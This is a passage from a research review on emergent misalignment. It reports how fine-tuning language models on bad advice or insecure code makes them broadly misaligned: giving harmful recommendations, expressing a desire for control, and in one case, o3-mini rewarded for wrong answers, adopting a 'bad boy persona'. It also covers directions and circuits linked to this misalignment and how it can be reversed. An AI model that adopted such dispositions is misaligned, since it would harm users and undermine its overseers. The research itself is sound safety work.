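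*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules of step sizes, including some that repeatedly raised the step size to push the model out of one solution and into another. They looked for a run that had learned the advice equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere, and found no meaningful example. Misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. They point out that the runs could all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment.

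A simple, direct test would be to mix the weights of the starting model and a misaligned one in different proportions, then measure each mixture's loss on ordinary text and its rate of harmful answers. If the loss stayed low while the rate climbed, the real case would match the worked example.

### One direction in several models

Separately fine-tuned models can become misaligned in nearly the same way internally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed this for models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. At a given layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. They took the average activations for misaligned answers and subtracted the average for aligned ones. The result is a direction, $v$, which one can remove from any activation $h$ by computing

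$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

Removing a direction calculated from one model also reduced misalignment in models trained on different data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the cosine between directions from different models was mostly above 0.8. Two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the match is very close. It is still imperfect, because if two directions have a cosine of 0.8, removing one leaves 60% of the other's length.

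The likeness extends to the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They looked at attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the starting model, one at a time, and measured how far this pushed the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads, all three would share fewer than 0.001 heads on average.

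They then put the starting model's outputs back into each fine-tuned model's top five heads, and compared the result with replacing random heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

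The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Shared heads taken from one model and put into another had 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on how strongly that model preferred a misaligned answer.

These tests used only nine questions. More importantly, Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three misaligned directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written. Three closely related models reading identical text would probably yield similar directions even if they had become misaligned in different ways. Using the same answers doesn't explain why restoring the heads worked, but it may have made the three rankings look more alike than they are.

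### Does fine-tuning select a ready-made disposition?

One explanation for the likeness is that the starting model already contains a few broad dispositions and fine-tuning strengthens one of them. Wang and colleagues argue for a version of this. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler features, on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

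Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues call the strongest a "toxic persona" feature, because the pretraining documents that activate it most are usually quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined.

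They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones. When the fine-tuning data contains bad advice, strengthening a bad character lowers the loss, because that character is more likely to give such advice. But the character also has many other habits, and the model acquires those too.

Reinforcement learning provides some support for this. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, so the details of the misbehaviour probably came from the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

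Even so, the character a model takes on depends on the fine-tuning data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. None of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. If fine-tuning draws on features the pretrained model already has, different datasets combine them differently.

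The rival explanation is that similar data produce similar changes in any model. The medical, financial and sports datasets all pair requests for advice with harmful answers, so models trained on them might end up alike whatever they started from. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the data and the starting model one at a time.

### The same model with different data

Li and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and compared datasets in different formats. One set of conversations expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which can also cause misalignment. They rewrote some conversations as programming tasks with the same content. For each pair of fine-tuned models, they calculated the cosine between the two misaligned directions:

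| Starting model | First dataset | Second dataset | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

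Models fine-tuned from the same starting model therefore don't always share a direction. The OLMo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The low cosines can be consistent with the finding that one feature was more active in all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models, including those trained on code, because a direction combines many features. Suppose fine-tuning on advice changes three features by (1, 3, 0), and fine-tuning on code changes them by (1, 0, 3). Both changes raise the first feature, but the cosine between them is only 0.1. Such differences could explain the low cosines, but not why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

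Misalignment also spread unevenly across questions. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 questions that people had put to chatbots were from the fine-tuning data in the starting model's activations. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead told models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is generalization from particular data rather than a switch to an evil character.

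The correlation of −0.73 is between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it overstates how predictable individual answers are. The result also doesn't rule out the starting model's influence, because that model's activations determine which questions count as close to the data. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variance.

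The task a model is fine-tuned on seems to affect how misalignment spreads more than the field does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one task in one field, such as tutoring in medicine, and tested them on other combinations of task and field. Misalignment usually carried over more strongly to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field. This may help explain why fine-tuning on medical advice and on financial advice produces such similar directions.

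### The same data with different models

After Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same insecure code, all four began to insert code into answers to unrelated questions. Each model gave 4 such answers out of 115 before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards. This supports the idea that similar data can cause similar changes in any model, but unwanted code is much closer to the training data than advice to commit a crime is.

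The internal directions didn't clearly carry over between families. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers containing unwanted code by 21 to 51. To transfer a direction, Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's. Six of the 12 transferred directions also reduced the number, by 13 to 46 answers, but random or perpendicular directions of the same size did about as well. The effect therefore came from disturbing the model rather than from a direction the two families share. The maps may have been too crude, since Syed fitted them on only 115 questions.

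This result, compared with the close match among models from one checkpoint, suggests that the starting model plays a role. So does the wide range of scores that Domingues and colleagues found across eight models with identical data. But those models differed in architecture, pretraining text and post-training, so the scores don't show which of these differences mattered.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Askin and colleagues trained a small model on meaningless symbol sequences, with two possible rules for choosing the answer in each task. They then taught it to use the first rule everywhere, and fine-tuned it to use the second in one task and field. After fine-tuning on a hard task, the switch spread more widely if a larger share of the pretraining examples had used the second rule. Pretraining can therefore affect how far narrow fine-tuning generalizes, though neither rule in this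 experiment was harmful.

A similar experiment with real text is feasible because Tice and colleagues have already pretrained four models that differ only in their pretraining text about AI systems. Fine-tuning all four on the same bad advice would show whether pretraining on stories about badly behaved AI makes emergent misalignment more likely.

### How easily can the change be reversed?

If fine-tuning causes misalignment mostly by strengthening an existing disposition, a little training on good answers might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on 120 correct answers about health, which were unrelated to programming, lowered the share to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues likewise found that training on good answers for almost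 any combination of task and field reduced misalignment to nearly zero.

Reversal may be harder than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched between fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behaviour, and the model was then harder to misalign again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further harmful advice could make the recovered model misaligned again. The model may have been responding partly to the change in length rather than content.

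Some of the starting model's internal structure survives the fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The paper then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction calculated from the original model. Depending on the method, this reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8%, which corrected at most about half of the misalignment. It also raised honesty on a separate test above the original model's level.

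A model that behaves well on general questions may still retain what it learned in the original fine-tuning. After Wang and colleagues' corrective training, the model trained on correct health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. They suggest that unrelated good examples mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading, while examples from the original field do more to undo what the model learned.
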